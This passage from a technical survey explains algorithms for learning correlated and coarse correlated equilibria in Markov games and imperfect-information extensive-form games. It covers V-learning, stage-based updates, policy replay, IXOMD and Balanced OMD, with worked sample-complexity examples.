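The proof starts from generalized circuits, which have nodes with values between 0 and 1 and gates that relate those values, for instance by requiring one node's value to equal a weighted sum of two others. The connections may form loops. Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. In the game, each node becomes a state whose player chooses 0 or 1, and the node's value is the probability of choosing 1. Additional states and rewards for each gate give some player a reason to deviate unless the gate holds. With only two players, the rewards that different gates require at a shared node can conflict,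 so Daskalakis and colleagues insert chains of gates that copy the node's value, and each copy can have its own rewards.

A small loop of conditions shows why it helps to let a policy depend on the step. Suppose that $x$ must equal $y$ and $y$ must equal $1-x$. A stationary policy has to satisfy both conditions at once, which is possible only at $x=y=1/2$. If the policy can depend on the step, $x$ at each step only has to equal $y$ at the next step, and $y$ only has to equal $1-x$ at the next step. Starting from $(x,y)=(0,0)$ at the end and working backwards gives $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and then $(0,0)$ again, so the values keep cycling while satisfying every condition. In 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman proposed cyclic equilibria of this sort as an alternative to stationary ones.

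*On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) had already shown that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium from every state is PPAD-complete in discounted games. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, so finding a stationary CCE of this kind is no harder than PPAD.

### Faster algorithms

SPoCMAR demands the same number of visits, $J$, at every well-visited pair, however rarely play reaches it. Since $J$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and the rarest pairs appear once in about $1/p$ trajectories, the product grows as $1/\epsilon^3$. Errors at rare pairs matter less, however. If a policy reaches state $x$ with probability $q_x$ at some step, $T$ trajectories give an estimate with an error of about $H/\sqrt{q_xT}$. This contributes $q_x$ times as much to the average error, and the sum over all states is

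$$\sum_x q_x\frac{H}{\sqrt{q_xT}}=H\sum_x\sqrt{\frac{q_x}{T}}\le H\sqrt{\frac ST}.$$

To make this small, $T$ only has to grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. Daskalakis and colleagues suspected that such a rate would require optimistic bonuses that shrink gradually as visits accumulate, instead of disappearing all at once.

Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, reached a $1/\epsilon^2$ rate with a method they call policy replay. The players keep a set of policies and regularly replace their entire data set with new trajectories from these policies, because old data would reflect how the other players used to behave. The sample complexity is of order $H^6S^2N/\epsilon^2$ for a CCE and $H^6S^2N^2/\epsilon^2$ for a correlated equilibrium. Wang and others independently found a similar algorithm with the same rate for a CCE.

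For five states, two actions and a permitted gain of 0.1 per step, the formulas give the following numbers, without constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Equilibrium | Trajectories, $H=4$ | Trajectories, $H=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Learning | EFCE | $10^{22}$ | $10^{29}$ |
| SPoCMAR | CCE | 4 billion | 520 billion |
| Cui and colleagues | CCE | 1.3 million | 20 million |
| Cui and colleagues | Correlated equilibrium | 2.6 million | 41 million |

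*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) still lists $H^6S^2N/\epsilon^2$ as the best known rate for a CCE when the number of states is small, and notes that the dependence on $S$ could be improved. Its own algorithm is for games with too many states to visit one by one. Each player describes the value of their own actions with $d$ numerical features, so the number of samples needed depends on $d$ instead of $S$. Earlier rates for this setting are $M^4H^{10}d^4/\epsilon^4$ with $M$ players, from Cui and colleagues, and $M^2H^6d^4N^5/\epsilon^2$, from Wang and others. The 2024 algorithm combines their advantages, with a rate that scales as $1/\epsilon^2$ and depends only logarithmically on the number of actions.

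The factor $N^5$, which is 3.2 million for twenty actions, comes from random exploration. Wang and others need a fixed upper bound on how much a player could still gain by deviating, and nobody knows how to prove one for the usual learning methods in this setting. They therefore let players try actions uniformly at random. The 2024 algorithm replaces the fixed bound with an estimate that may be random, as long as it is rarely too low and its average is small.

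*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes stronger access to the game. Its learner can request new samples at any state it has visited before, so it does not need a stored policy to get back there. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* gives this method's rate as $M^2d^2H^6/\epsilon^2$.

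Some recent results have even faster rates, but in rounds of policy updates rather than sampled trajectories. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) reaches a correlated equilibrium with an error of about $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, and *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* reaches a CCE with an error of order $\log T/T$. These rates cannot hold in the number of samples when rewards are noisy, because even telling an action with an average reward of 0.5 from one with an average reward of $0.5+\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples.

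### Swaps and shared randomness

Unlike Brown's EFCE, SPoCMAR's CCE does not rule out gains from swapping individual recommendations. The correlated equilibria of Cui and colleagues do rule them out. These equilibria also satisfy Brown's condition once $\epsilon$ is rescaled, because the recommendations at different pairs are independent. The players can therefore reach Brown's target with only polynomial dependence on the horizon. The sink-game proof would also work for SPoCMAR with low-swap-regret learners, since it uses only a bound on the local gain at each pair.

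These algorithms need shared random numbers during learning, whereas Brown's players need them only afterwards. A stored policy consists of records of joint actions, and the players must choose the same entry at each pair to reproduce it. For example, play might move to a certain state only if twenty players all go to the same concert. A policy that sends everyone to Bach or everyone to Stravinsky always reaches that state. If each player tossed their own coin to choose a concert, they would reach it about once in 524,000 trajectories, and the stored policy would be useless for collecting data there.

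In every trajectory, SPoCMAR therefore uses a shared random number at nearly every step before the one where the players are learning. It uses on the order of $H^{11}S^3N/\epsilon^3$ of them in total, up to logarithms. The paper gives $H^7$ instead of $H^{11}$, but this does not follow from its own value of $K$. As in Parallel Local Learning, the players don't have to exchange messages. Policy replay also uses correlated policies, so it needs shared random numbers or a central coordinator.

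## Freezing values for one stage at a time

SPoCMAR avoids exponential complexity by relearning every value in repeated passes through the game. V-learning makes no such passes, and players never have to discard what they learned at earlier steps when an estimate at a later step changes. Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu introduced it in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games, and later work extended it to games with many players. The players update their value estimates during ordinary play and need no shared random numbers until learning is over. V-learning's output policy is more complicated than SPoCMAR's because the players must remember which past trajectory they are replaying.

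### Averages that favour recent visits

As in Parallel Local Learning, each player has a bandit learner, a counter and one value estimate for every pair $(x,h)$, and the estimate starts at $H-h+1$. In *V-Learning*, however, the estimate changes after every visit. On visit number $t$, player $i$ receives the reward $u_i$, sees the next state $x'$ and sets

$$\tilde V_i(x,h)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_i(x,h)+\alpha_t\big(u_i+\hat V_i(x',h+1)+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

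The estimate $\hat V_i(x,h)$ is the smaller of this number and $H-h+1$. The bonus $\beta_t$ is of order $\sqrt{H^3N/t}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the largest number of actions any player has. The bonus keeps the estimate optimistic and shrinks gradually as visits accumulate, whereas Parallel Local Learning removes the optimism about a pair all at once.

With $H=10$, the hundredth visit has a weight of $\alpha_{100} = 10\%$, compared with 1% in a plain average. After $t$ visits, the oldest $m$ together have a weight of about $(m/t)^{H+1}$, so with $H=10$ the older half of the visits makes up about 1/2,048 of the estimate and the latest tenth about 69%. The low weight on early visits matters because they relied on estimates for the next step that were still far too high.

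The learner at the pair has to keep its regret low under the same weights, which change with every visit. Ordinary bandit guarantees weight all rounds equally, so *V-Learning* adapts an algorithm and proves a separate bound on its weighted regret. For a correlated equilibrium, the bound must apply to weighted swap regret.

### Dividing visits into stages

Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the shifting weights with stages. A stage here is a run of visits to one pair, unlike in SPoCMAR, where a stage covers the whole game. The first stage has $e_1=H$ visits, and the later lengths follow the rule

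$$e_{i+1}=\Big\lfloor\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)e_i\Big\rfloor .$$

During a stage, the pair's value estimate stays fixed. At the end, each player replaces it with the average of reward plus next-state estimate over that stage alone, adds a bonus of $6\sqrt{H^2N\iota/n}$, where $n$ is the length of the stage and $\iota$ a logarithmic factor, and caps the result at $H-h+1$. The learner then starts afresh, with equal probabilities for all actions. For $H=10$, the stages grow as follows:

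| Stage | Visits in this stage | Visits so far | Share of visits in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 11 | 21 | 52% |
| 3 | 12 | 33 | 36% |
| 4 | 13 | 46 | 28% |
| 5 | 14 | 60 | 23% |
| 10 | 19 | 145 | 13% |
| 20 | 42 | 445 | 9.4% |
| 30 | 103 | 1,156 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 665 | 7,431 | 8.9% |

Without rounding, the share would settle at $1/(H+1)$, or 9.1%, so the players ignore about ten elevenths of their data whenever they update an estimate.

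The early stages have no effect on the estimates, because the bonus alone exceeds the largest possible value. At the first step, this lasts until a stage has more than $36N\iota$ visits. With two actions and $\iota=30$, that is 2,160 visits in one stage, or about 24,000 in total. At the last step of a ten-step game, where the largest possible value is 1, a stage needs 100 times as many visits.

Mao and colleagues say the stages give each learner a "stage-wise stationary" environment. The rewards at $(x,h)$ include the estimates for step $h+1$, and each estimate changes only when a stage ends at its state. After 7,431 visits to a next state, its estimate has changed at most 50 times, compared with up to 7,431 times in the original V-learning. If play visits $(x,h)$ and the next state at steady rates, the next state's visit count grows by about 10% during one stage at $(x,h)$, so its estimate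 changes about once.

The environment is still not strictly stationary. Stages at different pairs end at different times, so an estimate for the next step can change in the middle of a stage, and the other players adjust their play after every visit. The guarantee does not need stationarity, because the learner's regret bound holds for any sequence of rewards. Stages help in practice because all visits in a stage have equal weight, so the players can use a standard bandit algorithm. Mao and colleagues choose Exp3 with implicit exploration, much like the learners in SPoCMAR.

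### Why no earlier state needs a reset

Parallel Local Learning needs resets because its output draws from each pair's record independently. V-learning's output links the draws, so when it repeats the players' behaviour from a past trajectory, it continues with the behaviour that trajectory's estimates were based on. Those estimates stay valid for the continuation, even if the players have since revised them.

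To play the output policy of the stage-based version, the players use shared random numbers to pick one of the $T$ trajectories, say number $k$. At each step they then do the following:

1. They see the current state $x$ and find the last stage at $(x,h)$ that was complete before trajectory $k$.
2. They pick one visit from that stage at random, and $k$ becomes the number of the trajectory in which it took place.
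3. Each player draws an action from the distribution that their own learner used on that visit.

At the next step, the players start from the new $k$ and look up the stage that produced the next state's estimate in trajectory $k$. Apart from the bonus and sampling noise, that estimate is what they can expect to earn from that state on.

In the two-step game, Parallel Local Learning deletes player 1's early choices of Right. V-learning keeps them in the output, because the first $k$ can refer to any trajectory, but their share shrinks as $T$ grows. If they make up 1% of play at the first state, player 1 gains only 0.006 by always going Left.

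The stage lengths limit how much errors grow as they pass from the last step back to the first. The average over a stage of $e_i$ visits serves as the estimate during the next $e_{i+1}$ visits. An error on one visit has weight $1/e_i$ in that average, so its total weight over the next stage is $e_{i+1}/e_i$, which is at most $1+1/H$. Over $H$ steps, errors therefore grow by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is 2.59 for ten steps and stays below 2.72 for any $H$. If each stage were twice as long as the one before, the factor for ten steps would be 1,024. A plain average over all visits has no such limit, because an early error would remain in every later estimate.

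Slow growth therefore replaces the resets, but it makes each estimate less accurate. A pair that play reaches with probability $q_x$ has about $q_xT/H$ visits in its latest stage, so its bonus is of order $H\sqrt{NH/(q_xT)}$. Averaging over the states, as in the calculation for policy replay, and adding up the $H$ steps gives a total error of order

$$H\cdot H\sqrt{\frac{HSN}{T}}=\sqrt{\frac{H^5SN}{T}}.$$

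Setting this equal to the permitted gain $\epsilon$ gives $T=H^5SN/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. One of the five powers of $H$ comes from using only the latest stage.

### A policy that remembers its place in the past

A policy is Markov if the players' actions depend only on the current state and step. In V-learning's output policy, the actions also depend on $k$, which the players carry from one step to the next. *V-Learning* describes this policy as a nested mixture of Markov policies, because each visit in the mixture leads to another mixture at the next step.

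The number $k$ always decreases. Suppose $H=10$, play visits every pair at a steady rate, and the first draw is trajectory 1,000,000. Each step reduces $k$ by about 9% on average, so the tenth action typically comes from around trajectory 386,000, and never from before about 149,000. If stages doubled in length, the replay could go back to the players' first trajectories.

The players have to store their whole learning history. *V-Learning* gives the storage as about $HSTN$ numbers per player, compared with $HSN$ for a Markov policy. With eight steps, five states, two actions and 512,000 trajectories, the history takes 41 million numbers, while a Markov policy takes only 80 numbers. Each trajectory changes one distribution per step, so storing only the changes reduces the history to about 8 million numbers. With many players, this is still far less storage than a table of all joint actions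 needs.

A plain mixture of the $T$ policy profiles used during learning would be simpler, since the players could follow one profile for the whole trajectory. But if it had the same guarantee, all players would have sublinear regret while learning. Foster and colleagues' theorem rules this out for polynomial-time algorithms with memoryless policies, unless polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD.

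The guarantee also covers players who use memory to deviate. A player who watches the others' early moves may be able to guess which part of the past they are replaying. To allow for this, the proof shows that even a deviator who learns $k$ after every step gains no more than the error bound.

In two-player zero-sum games, *V-Learning* can produce a Markov policy if the players never let an estimate rise. This is safe because all Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value and the estimates are upper bounds on it, so a lower estimate is always closer to that value. Each player's policy at a pair is then a weighted average of their past distributions there. General games have no unique equilibrium value, so the same argument does not work for them.

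### How many trajectories it takes

*V-Learning* and Mao and colleagues prove the same rates: $H^5SN/\epsilon^2$ for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) and $H^5SN^2/\epsilon^2$ for a correlated equilibrium, up to logarithms. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently reached the same rate for a CCE, but need $H^6SN^2/\epsilon^2$ trajectories for a correlated equilibrium, because they use a slightly different swap-regret algorithm. In all these rates, $\epsilon$ bounds the total gain from deviating. For five states, two actions and a permitted gain of 0.1 per step, the formulas give the following numbers, again without constants and logarithms:

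| Result | Equilibrium | Trajectories, $H=4$ | Trajectories, $H=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V-Learning*, Mao and colleagues | CCE | 64,000 | 512,000 |
| *V-Learning*, Mao and colleagues | Correlated equilibrium | 128,000 | 1.0 million |
| Song and colleagues | Correlated equilibrium | 512,000 | 8.2 million |
| Lower bound, $H^3SN/\epsilon^2$ | Any | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Parallel Local Learning needs many orders of magnitude more trajectories. Policy replay, which does produce a Markov policy, needs $HS$ times as many for a CCE, or 20 and 40 times as many in these examples. Mao and colleagues consider the same swaps as Brown, which depend on the recommendation, the state and the step. *V-Learning* and Song and colleagues also let the swaps depend on earlier states and actions. The comparison with Brown's algorithm is fair for the correlated equilibria because a correlated equilibrium in either sense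 satisfies Brown's condition once $\epsilon$ is rescaled. If the players accepted a policy with memory, they could therefore reach Brown's target with polynomially many trajectories before Brown's paper appeared.

Every algorithm needs at least about $H^3SN/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, because this many are necessary even for a single player. *V-Learning* attributes one of its two extra powers of $H$ to the learning rate. A regret bound that accounts for the variance of the rewards might remove the other.

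### The limits with a simulator

More precise limits are available for learners who can sample any joint action at any pair. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the results for this setting. The most direct method samples every joint action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. It needs about

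$$\frac{H^4S\prod_iN_i}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples, where $N_i$ is player $i$'s number of actions and the product runs over all players. The algorithm of Li and colleagues, whose rate appeared earlier, replaces the product with the sum $\sum_iN_i$.

Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound. With fewer than about $H^4S\max_iN_i/\epsilon^2$ samples, every method fails with probability at least 1/4 in some game. The algorithm of Li and colleagues is therefore optimal up to constants and logarithms for a fixed number of players. For many players, there is a gap between the sum of the $N_i$ in the algorithm's sample count and their maximum in the lower bound. With twenty players, two actions each, three states, ten steps and a permitted total gain of 1, the direct method needs 31 billion samples and the algorithm of Li and colleagues needs 1.2 million, while the lower bound is 60,000.

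Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is the true limit, because V-learning's rate already depends only on the maximum, although its dependence on the horizon is worse. These rates are measured in single samples, and each trajectory contains $H$ samples. V-learning's 600,000 trajectories in the example are therefore 6 million samples, and its rate is a factor of $H^2$ above the conjectured limit.

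### Stages that adapt to the other players

The algorithms in two papers from 2026 adjust the stage lengths during play. Both papers study games in which a player's immediate reward depends only on the state, the player's own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total electricity demand, but the next state can depend on the joint action in any way.

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) multiplies the usual growth of a stage by a factor $\lambda\le1$. The more the aggregate fluctuated during the last stage, the closer $\lambda$ is to 1 and the more data the players collect before the next update. Stages are therefore never longer than in the original scheme, and they are shorter when the others' play varies little. Within a stage, the players use the bandit algorithm Tsallis-INF. The paper states the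 familiar rate of $H^5SN/\epsilon^2$ for a CCE.

This result has two problems. First, rounding can stop the stages from growing. In a ten-step game with $\lambda=0.95$, the second stage would have $0.95\times1.1\times10=10.45$ visits, which rounds down to 10. The same happens at every later stage until the fluctuations push $\lambda$ to 1. With only ten visits in a stage, the bonus is larger than any possible value, so the estimates would never leave their optimistic starting point. Second, the proof assumes that the regret bound of Tsallis-INF holds with high probability, but the bound limits only the expected regret.

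Huang and colleagues test the algorithm on a two-step game in which two fishermen choose between heavy and light fishing, and heavy fishing makes a low stock more likely at the second step. Each player's reward settles at about 19.2 to 19.5, higher than when each player runs ordinary Q-learning and ignores the other. The test does not measure how much a player could gain by deviating.

*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) fixes both problems. Every stage is at least one visit longer than the last, and the learner is a version of Exp3 whose regret bound holds with high probability. Each player also knows their own reward function, so after seeing the aggregate they can work out the immediate reward each action would have given. They use the average of these results to predict the next round. The value of the next state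 remains bandit feedback, because players see only where the chosen action led.

This extra information reduces the error bound for a stage, but not by much when many steps remain. Apart from a term that depends on how good the predictions are, the guaranteed reduction is

$$\Big(2\sqrt N-\frac{3}{\sqrt2}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n}},$$

while the bound itself can be as large as $6j\sqrt{N\iota/n}$ with $j$ steps left. For two actions and ten steps, that is 0.7 compared with up to 85, in units of $\sqrt{\iota/n}$. The immediate reward is then only a small part of what is at stake. If the players could also predict the next state's value to within 10% of the remaining reward, and had at least 13 actions, a modified algorithm would halve the upper limit to $3j\sqrt{N\iota/n}$.

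The overall rates are still $H^5SN/\epsilon^2$ for a CCE and $H^5SN^2/\epsilon^2$ for a correlated equilibrium. In a simulated electricity grid where users shift their demand in response to prices, Mu and colleagues report smaller gains from deviating than with earlier stage-based methods, and similar user rewards.

### Convergence with exact feedback

The faster convergence in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* depends on much richer feedback. The 2025 paper assumes that in every round, each player can query two oracles about any state and any of their own actions. One returns the exact expected reward and the other the exact next-state probabilities, given the other players' current policies. The players therefore update all states in every round and need not explore. The algorithm uses V-learning's learning rate and nested output. The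 paper mentions that players could approximate the oracles by sampling, but leaves the analysis of that case to future work.

The constants are also large. For two players with two actions each and two steps, the bound guarantees that the gain from deviating is at most 0.1 per step after about 65 million rounds. The best earlier analysis of this kind would apply to such a game only after about 3 billion rounds. In simulations of nine random games of this size, the gain from deviating fell at roughly the predicted rate. However, the players' actions did not affect the transitions in those games, and the state always stayed the same with probability 0.8.

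## Games with hidden information on a tree

Parallel Local Learning, SPoCMAR and V-learning require all players to see the same state. Poker players see only their own cards, so they have to learn at their own information sets. The results in this section cover extensive-form games with perfect recall and unknown chance moves. After each trajectory, a player knows only the information sets they reached, the actions they took and the rewards they received.

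Locking is still unnecessary when a game on a tree has hidden information, because players can keep their regret low against any opponents in polynomial time per trajectory, and low regret leads to an equilibrium. Most of the theory covers two-player zero-sum games in which one player has $X$ information sets with $A$ actions each and the other has $Y$ information sets with $B$ actions each. Here $\epsilon$ bounds the sum of both players' gains from deviating.

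### The sequence form

In a small card game, chance deals player 1 a low or a high card with equal probability, and player 2 does not see it. At step 1, player 1 bets or passes while player 2 calls or folds. At step 2, player 1 knows what player 2 did and either raises or holds. Player 1 has two information sets at step 1 and eight at step 2.

Suppose player 1 bets on a low card with probability 0.8 and, if called, raises with probability 0.5. Player 2 calls 60% of the time. A trajectory then contains a low card, a bet, a call and a raise with probability

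$$(0.5\times0.6)\times(0.8\times0.5)=0.3\times0.4=0.12.$$

The factor 0.3 depends only on chance and player 2, and the factor 0.4 only on player 1. This separation is always possible with perfect recall, because only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of their information sets. The player's factor is called the realisation plan. For an information set $x_h$ at step $h$ and an action $a_h$, it is

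$$\mu(x_h,a_h)=\prod_{k=1}^{h}\mu(a_k\mid x_k),$$

where $x_1,a_1,\dots,x_h,a_h$ is the unique sequence that ends there. A list of such numbers describes a valid policy if none is negative and the numbers at each information set add up to the number for the move that led to it. After a bet on a low card and a call, for example, the entries for raising and holding must add up to 0.8. This description of a policy is the sequence form. It takes $XA$ numbers, or 20 in the card game, where player 1 has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ deterministic policies.

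In the sequence form, a player's expected total reward is

$$V=\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\,c(x)\,\bar r(x,a).$$

Here $c(x)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to $x$, and $\bar r(x,a)$ is the average reward for playing $a$ there. The total is linear in the player's own realisation plan but not in the probabilities at individual information sets, since the probabilities of betting and raising multiply.

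If player 2 starts to call only 10% of the time, $c(x)$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05 after a low card, a bet and a call. For player 1, this has the same effect as cutting the reward for raising there to one sixth. The available plans stay the same, so a changing opponent only changes the coefficients of a linear function on a fixed set, and standard algorithms keep regret low for any sequence of linear functions. In a stochastic game, several sequences of a player's own moves can lead to the same state, and an opponent can make one sequence more likely to reach it and another less likely. No single factor then describes the opponent's influence, and the 3-SAT barrier relies on such states.

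The same separation lets players learn locally without locking anything. If a player deviates to another plan, the probability of reaching $x$ in trajectory $t$ is the deviation's own factor, which is the same in every trajectory, times $c_t(x)$, which does not depend on the deviation. A learner at $x$ that keeps its regret low under the weights $c_t(x)$ therefore protects against all deviations that lead there. The regret bound holds even if the learner's losses change as play at later steps changes. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and others introduced in 2007, runs one such learner per information set.

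The players' average plans then form an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error equal to the sum of their regrets divided by the number of trajectories $T$. The average must be taken over the realisation plans, not over the probabilities at each information set. For example, suppose that in half of all trajectories player 1 always bets on a low card and raises 90% of the time when called. In the other half, player 1 never bets on a low card but would raise 10% of the time if called after betting. The average plan has 0.5 for betting and 0.45 for raising after a call, so its probability of raising there is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Averaging the probabilities directly would give 0.5, because it gives half the weight to policies that never reach the information set.

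### Losses from a single trajectory

Algorithms for this setting usually work with losses, which are 1 minus the reward at each step. A player who has seen one trajectory knows the losses only along its path, while the linear function has a coefficient $\ell(x,a)$ for every information set and action. An importance-weighted estimate fills the gap. It is zero for everything the trajectory missed, and for the moves the player made it is

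$$\hat\ell(x,a)=\frac{1-r}{\mu(x,a)}.$$

The division makes up for how rarely the player goes there, so the estimate is right on average. It can also be very large. Suppose that player 1 has learned to bet on a low card only 10% of the time and to raise after a call only 10% of the time, and that raising there earns nothing. The true coefficient is 0.3. With $\mu(x,a)=0.01$, play gets there in 3 of every 1,000 trajectories, and the estimate is then 100. The table compares this with two alternatives:

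| Estimate | Divisor | Value when reached | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | 0.01 | 100 | 0.30 | 5.5 |
| With 0.01 added to the divisor | 0.02 | 50 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| From uniformly random play by player 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

In a longer game with ten such decisions, the first estimate could reach ten billion.

Players could limit the size of the estimates by exploring at random with some small probability at every information set. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) explains why this works badly. If each action has probability at least $\eta$, a sequence of $d$ actions is only guaranteed a probability of $\eta^d$, so the regret bound grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. More exploration raises this minimum probability, but the exploratory moves add to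 the regret.

Farina and Sandholm instead explore more where the rest of the tree is larger. Their learner is not given the tree in advance and discovers each decision point when play first reaches it. With high probability, its regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ whatever the opponents do. The average regret therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, and reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ trajectories. They left open whether regret of order $\sqrt T$ was possible.

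### IXOMD

Later in 2021, Kozuno, Ménard and colleagues, in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games...*, reached order $\sqrt T$ with an algorithm called IXOMD. It uses implicit exploration, which adds a small constant $\gamma$ to the divisor:

$$\tilde\ell(x,a)=\frac{1-r}{\mu(x,a)+\gamma}.$$

The estimate is now too low on average but cannot exceed $1/\gamma$. In the second row of the table, $\gamma=0.01$ halves the average and cuts the variance to a quarter. The player makes no extra exploratory moves.

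The rest of the algorithm is online mirror descent. After each trajectory, the player picks the new plan that minimises

$$\eta\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\,\tilde\ell(x,a)+D(\mu\,\|\,\mu^t),$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate and $D$ is a distance from the current plan $\mu^t$. The distance adds up how much the action probabilities change at each information set, weighted by how often the new plan leads there. With this choice, the update affects only the information sets on the path just played, and the player can compute it backwards from the last step.

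In the card game, let $\eta=0.01$. Player 1 bets on a low card, is called, and then raises, which gives an estimated loss of 50. The player multiplies the weight of raising by $e^{-0.5}=0.607$. The weights now sum to $0.9+0.1\times0.607=0.961$, and rescaling them lowers the probability of raising from 10% to 6.3%. The player also multiplies the weight of betting by 0.961, so if betting had no loss of its own, its probability falls from 10% to 9.6%. The loss at step 2 thus affects step 1 within a single trajectory, without a stored value estimate that could become outdated.

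The proof splits the regret into three parts. Underestimating the player's own losses costs up to $\gamma XA$ per trajectory. Overestimating the losses of the best alternative plan costs up to about $X/\gamma$ in total, since each estimate can be as large as $1/\gamma$. The third part is the regret of mirror descent on the estimated losses. With the best $\gamma$ and $\eta$, all three are at most of order $X\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms and powers of $H$. Two players who both run IXOMD therefore need on the order of

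$$\frac{X^2A+Y^2B}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories. They don't have to know the tree. To set $\gamma$ and $\eta$, they need only $T$, the horizon and the number of actions.

### Balanced exploration

IXOMD adds the same $\gamma$ everywhere, although some information sets are much harder to reach than others. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) adjust $\gamma$ to the shape of the tree with a balanced exploration policy $\mu^*$ for each step $h$. Before step $h$, the policy chooses each action in proportion to the number of information sets at step $h$ that the action can still lead to. From step $h$ on, it chooses uniformly.

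Suppose Left leads to one information set at step 2 and Right leads to nine, depending on what chance and the opponent do. All ten have two actions. The balanced policy for step 2 goes Left with probability 0.1 and Right with probability 0.9. Its realisation plan is then 0.05 for each action after Left and 0.45 for each action after Right. The sum

$$\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu(x,a)}{\mu^*(x,a)}$$

over step 2 is $1/0.05=20$ for a plan $\mu$ that always goes Left and $9/0.45=20$ for one that always goes Right. It is 20 for every other plan too, because the number of information sets behind each action cancels. In general, the sum is the number of information sets at step $h$ times $A$, so it comes to $XA$ over all steps. If $\mu^*$ were the uniform policy, the sum at step 2 would be 4 for Left and 36 for Right.

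The difference is larger on deep, lopsided trees. In the earlier ten-step example with two actions and nine correct choices in a row, uniform play reaches the end of the path once in 512 trajectories. Suppose one mistake leaves the player with a single available action at every later step. Step 10 then has only ten information sets, one for each possible first mistake and one for none, so the balanced policy gets there with probability

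$$\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{8}{9}\times\dots\times\tfrac12=\tfrac1{10}.$$

Balanced OMD, the main algorithm of Bai and colleagues, adds $\gamma\mu^*(x,a)$ to the divisor instead of $\gamma$. The player does not actually play $\mu^*$. The underestimate now costs at most $\gamma$ times the loss that $\mu^*$ would have suffered, which is at most $\gamma H$ per trajectory. The overestimate costs at most about $XA/\gamma$ in total, by the sum above. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these two parts of the regret compare as follows:

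$$\text{IXOMD: }\ \gamma XAT+\frac X\gamma\ \to\ X\sqrt{AT},\qquad \text{Balanced OMD: }\ \gamma HT+\frac{XA}\gamma\ \to\ \sqrt{HXAT}.$$

The mirror descent part needs a similar correction, so Bai and colleagues also divide each term of the distance $D$ by $\mu^*(x,a)$. The total regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$, and two players need on the order of

$$\frac{H^3(XA+YB)}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories. For two players with 1,000 information sets each, two actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the rates without powers of $H$ fall from 400 million trajectories to 400,000.

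No algorithm can do better than order $(XA+YB)/\epsilon^2$. Bai and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every sequence of a player's $H$ actions leads to a different outcome. Learning the game then means finding the best of $A^H$ slot machines, where trying one gives no information about the others. Since $X$ is of order $A^{H-1}$ in this tree, $A^H$ is of order $XA$. The bound leaves a gap of a factor of $H^3$, which is usually small compared with $X$.

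Unlike IXOMD, Balanced OMD requires each player to know the shape of their own tree, but not any probabilities. Bai and colleagues also give a balanced version of CFR, which needs $H$ times as many trajectories because it plays a separate one to collect data for each step.

### Fixed sampling policies

Balanced OMD still divides by the probability of a whole sequence of moves under a policy that keeps changing, so its estimates can be large. This is a particular problem for neural networks, which tend to train badly on noisy targets. *Local and Adaptive Mirror Descents in Extensive-Form Games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2024) separates the policy that collects data from the policy being learned. In each round, player 1 plays a fixed sampling policy against player 2's current policy and learns from the resulting trajectory, and then the players swap roles for a second trajectory.

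A fixed sampling policy $\mu^s$ makes the divisor constant at each information set. LocalOMD can therefore build most of the divisor into that set's learning rate and divide only by the probability of the last action. The learners then receive numbers at most of order $HA$, whereas earlier methods may have to handle numbers as large as the total number of actions in the tree.

The regret of the learned policies is of order $\sqrt{H^3\kappa T}$, where $\kappa$ is the maximum over all plans $\mu$ of the sum of $\mu(x,a)/\mu^s(x,a)$ over the whole tree. A balanced sampling policy gives the lowest possible value, $\kappa=XA$, and therefore the same rate as Balanced OMD. Any other sampling policy that gives every action a positive probability also works, but with a larger $\kappa$. The regret bound excludes the rewards that players earn while sampling, so the method suits self-play training better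 than live play against strangers.

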